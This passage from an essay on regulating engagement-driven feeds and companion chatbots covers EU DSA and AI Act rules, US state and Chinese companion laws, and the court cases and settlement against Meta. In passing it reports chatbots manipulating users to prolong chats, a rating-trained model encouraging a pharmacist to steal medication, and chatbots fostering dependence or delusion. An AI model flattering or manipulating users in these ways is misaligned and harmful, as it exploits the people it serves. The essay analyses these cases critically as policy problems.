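The law firm Slaughter and May describes the first two cases. A preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything. The company can read the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer commitments. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IT-Online. For Meta, whose revenue was $201 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion. The Commission fined X €120 million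 under the DSA in December 2025, but that case concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than ranking.

The November finding comes closest to addressing the reward signal itself. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos, give more weight to users' stated preferences and test its algorithm regularly, according to Antena 3's Romanian report, *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. An official said this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed engagement-based recommendation, according to mitk.am's Armenian report, *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

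The effects of dropping viewing time as a signal are hard to predict. If TikTok gave more weight to comments instead, it could repeat Facebook's 2018 mistake and reward arguments. Giving more weight to the "Not interested" button would mostly help the few people who press it. The suggestion about regular testing may therefore matter more than the one about viewing time, provided the tests measure harm and last long enough.

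The process is also slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view of the recommender. In September 2026, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had obtained protections from Meta sooner. Eunews (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman replied that the American case had taken three years and that the Commission would not accept a deal with "just one or two safety measures".

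### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These requirements cover most of what an effective overseer needs, but neither article addresses bonuses for approving everything.

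Most systems rewarded by attention are not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes marking exams, sorting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not ranking posts or providing companionship. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. A companion chatbot could still fall under Article 14 if it also did something on the list, such as reading a user's emotions from their voice. The stove company's agent would normally fall outside Article 14, even if its posts were dangerous.

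A law amending the Act entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

### What the ban on manipulation requires someone to prove

Article 5 of the AI Act covers feeds and chatbots whether or not they are high-risk, and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. To show a breach of its main ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish that:

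- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A companion app that delays a user's goodbye could well count as manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to call the delay a significant harm. The most effective tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in the chat for 82 seconds longer. The regulator would have a much better case if a company released a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged a pharmacist to steal medication.

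The word "purposefully" could cause difficulty when nobody designed the manipulation and a model learned it from users' ratings. The Act's introductory recitals help, because they state that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. They also protect a company from responsibility for some outside influences it could not reasonably foresee, but a company whose own tests had revealed the behaviour would find it hard to rely on that protection.

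Causation is harder to prove for feeds, because a regulator would want a long comparison between rankers, which usually only the company can run.

A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. It could more easily protect a child or someone in extreme poverty than an adult whose only vulnerability is loneliness.

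### Laws for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. China published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and its rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post.

| Measure | Reward signal | Output | User in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | No rule | Must disclose that it is AI if users could be misled; break reminders and limits on sexual material for known minors | Must have a protocol against suicidal content and refer users to crisis services |
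| New York's companion law | No rule | Must remind users that they are not talking to a person, at least every three hours in a long session | Must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help |
| China's December 2025 draft | No dependence as a design goal; separate consent for training on conversations | Reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use | A person takes over if the user says they plan suicide |

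An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law lets injured users sue, which may push companies to take its other duties seriously. However, a company can meet all of those duties and still train its chatbot with a reward based on how long people stay.

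A crisis rule helps only when the system recognises a crisis. In either American state, someone who talks of suicide should get a referral, but someone who slips gradually into a delusion, as Allan Brooks did, might never trigger one. Reminding him that ChatGPT isn't a person would have done little good if he already knew that.

China's draft addresses the design more directly, but a ban on making dependence a goal might not cover dependence that nobody planned. A company that trained its AI on return visits could sincerely deny having such a goal. The rule on consent is easier to check, because a regulator can ask for the consent records and compare them with the training data. The rule still wouldn't prevent flattery if enough users consented.

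### What American courts have ordered

American courts have ordered more specific changes than the EU has, mostly for minors. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young Californian woman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Damages in such a case compensate one person but don't require the company to change its product.

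In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all, PPC Land reported. After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even in ways that harm teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its products for five years.

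KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day), hide like counts on young users' posts, and stop sending them notifications at night and during school. But Biedscheid refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, autoplay or infinite scroll. He had identified the pursuit of engagement as the cause of the nuisance, but concluded that the law kept him from changing the part of the product most directly designed to increase engagement. Meta said it would appeal.

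On 26 August Meta settled a separate federal case with 51 attorneys general, from most states and several territories, partway through the trial. The judge approved the deal within hours, according to KMUW's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denies liability. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms:

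- a daily limit of two hours for users under 18, which only a parent can lift;
- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it;
- no displayed counts of likes or reactions for users under 18;
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised;
- an independent auditor who can report concerns to the attorneys general.

These are real changes, and the time limits apply by default. But a ranker can still be trained to maximise engagement within the two hours. A teenager who spends less time on the personalised feed might see less harmful material in total, but no less per minute.

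Some of the settlement's terms depend on what Meta's competitors do. If other large platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and its nighttime block grows to nine hours. About 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting several of the measures and each making a matching payment, according to the privacy association IAPP. These conditions give the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's rivals, and they also let Meta avoid the strictest limits while its rivals have none.

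The total is less certain, with some reports giving $17 billion and others $18 billion. Meta's figure for the 30% implies about $17.7 billion over ten years, which is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. In *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), James Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, called the deal proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". That prospect probably helped produce the settlement. But Meta will owe the fixed part of the money however its feeds perform, so from now on the pressure on Meta has to come mostly from the product terms and the threat of further lawsuits.

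Court orders have changed less in cases over chatbots. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reported that Biedscheid told Meta to prevent minors in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. This regulates the chatbots' output, so Meta could comply by adding a filter without changing the model's training. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The settlement meant no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025.

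The suits against OpenAI concern the reward signal more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025, alleging that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If a court accepted the parents' theory, it would still have to choose between ordering better crisis responses, which are fairly easy to specify, and ordering changes to how the company trains its models.

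### Whether a ranking formula is protected speech

Biedscheid based his refusal on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He wrote that the state's request would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed", according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* argues more broadly that if courts treat decisions about how to present users' posts as product design, almost any site could face a lawsuit over what its users write. Every website has to make those decisions, even if it just puts the newest posts first.

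By contrast, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Meta, Google and TikTok had challenged the law on First Amendment grounds. Davila later declined to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal and reaffirmed that their algorithms are not protected expression, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*.

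In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to allow or promote as expressive when they follow the platform's own standards, but it expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that ranks posts almost entirely by predicted reactions may therefore have a weaker free speech claim than one whose staff decide what deserves promotion. Facebook's old principle of staying neutral between posts could weaken its claim.

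An order to show fewer sad videos singles out a subject, and a government could use the same power against criticism. An order to give viewing time less weight applies to every video, whatever its content. That order would still change which videos people see, so the objection remains, but it gives officials much less power to favour one opinion over another.

The California case is also evidence about whether competition stops companies from reforming. The law applies to Meta's rivals as well, yet all three companies opposed it. They might lose money even if they all changed together, or they might object mainly to government control of their feeds. Meta's support for common time limits suggests that it will accept some rules if its rivals must follow them too.

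### Expertise and compliance on paper

Regulators also depend on the companies' knowledge. TikTok accused the Commission of misrepresenting its platform's architecture, and few outsiders can judge whether that is true. Biedscheid rejected stricter age checks partly because he thought the technology was unproven. A regulator would probably choose a worse reply weight than X's engineers would.

A regulator can make the company run a long comparison, have an independent expert check the method, and require a change if the results show serious harm. The regulator doesn't have to pick the weight itself. The company would supply the expertise but could no longer decide alone whether to act on the results. The DSA already lets the Commission demand explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tests it.

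Outside researchers also need representative data. Meta has promised to share data with an independent research foundation, but only from users who consent. Teenagers who are hiding their use from their parents may be among the least likely to consent and among those at greatest risk. A random sample with strong privacy protections would be more informative.

The hardest problem is probably that companies can comply with a rule without changing how most people use their products. The DSA made TikTok offer a feed without personalisation, but an official told reporters that only 0.2% of users choose it. The states questioned the head of Instagram about "Take a Break", a feature that Meta had promoted as a protection for teenagers although few of them used it. The American settlement also makes the non-personalised feed optional. Parents can require it, as the privacy group EPIC points out,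 but many won't.

A company can also meet a numerical target without helping anyone. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, but a quick message rejecting a valid complaint might count as a response. The auditor could discover this by reading a sample of reports and checking what happened to the posts.

Regulators can reply that they have started to judge measures by their results. The Commission rejected TikTok's screen-time tools because they didn't work well enough, and an official said that pressing "Not interested" must have a lasting effect on the feed. New Mexico's order is weaker in this respect because it requires a public report every six months on how far Meta has implemented each change. Such a report could show that the company turned off notifications at night, but not whether teenagers slept better.
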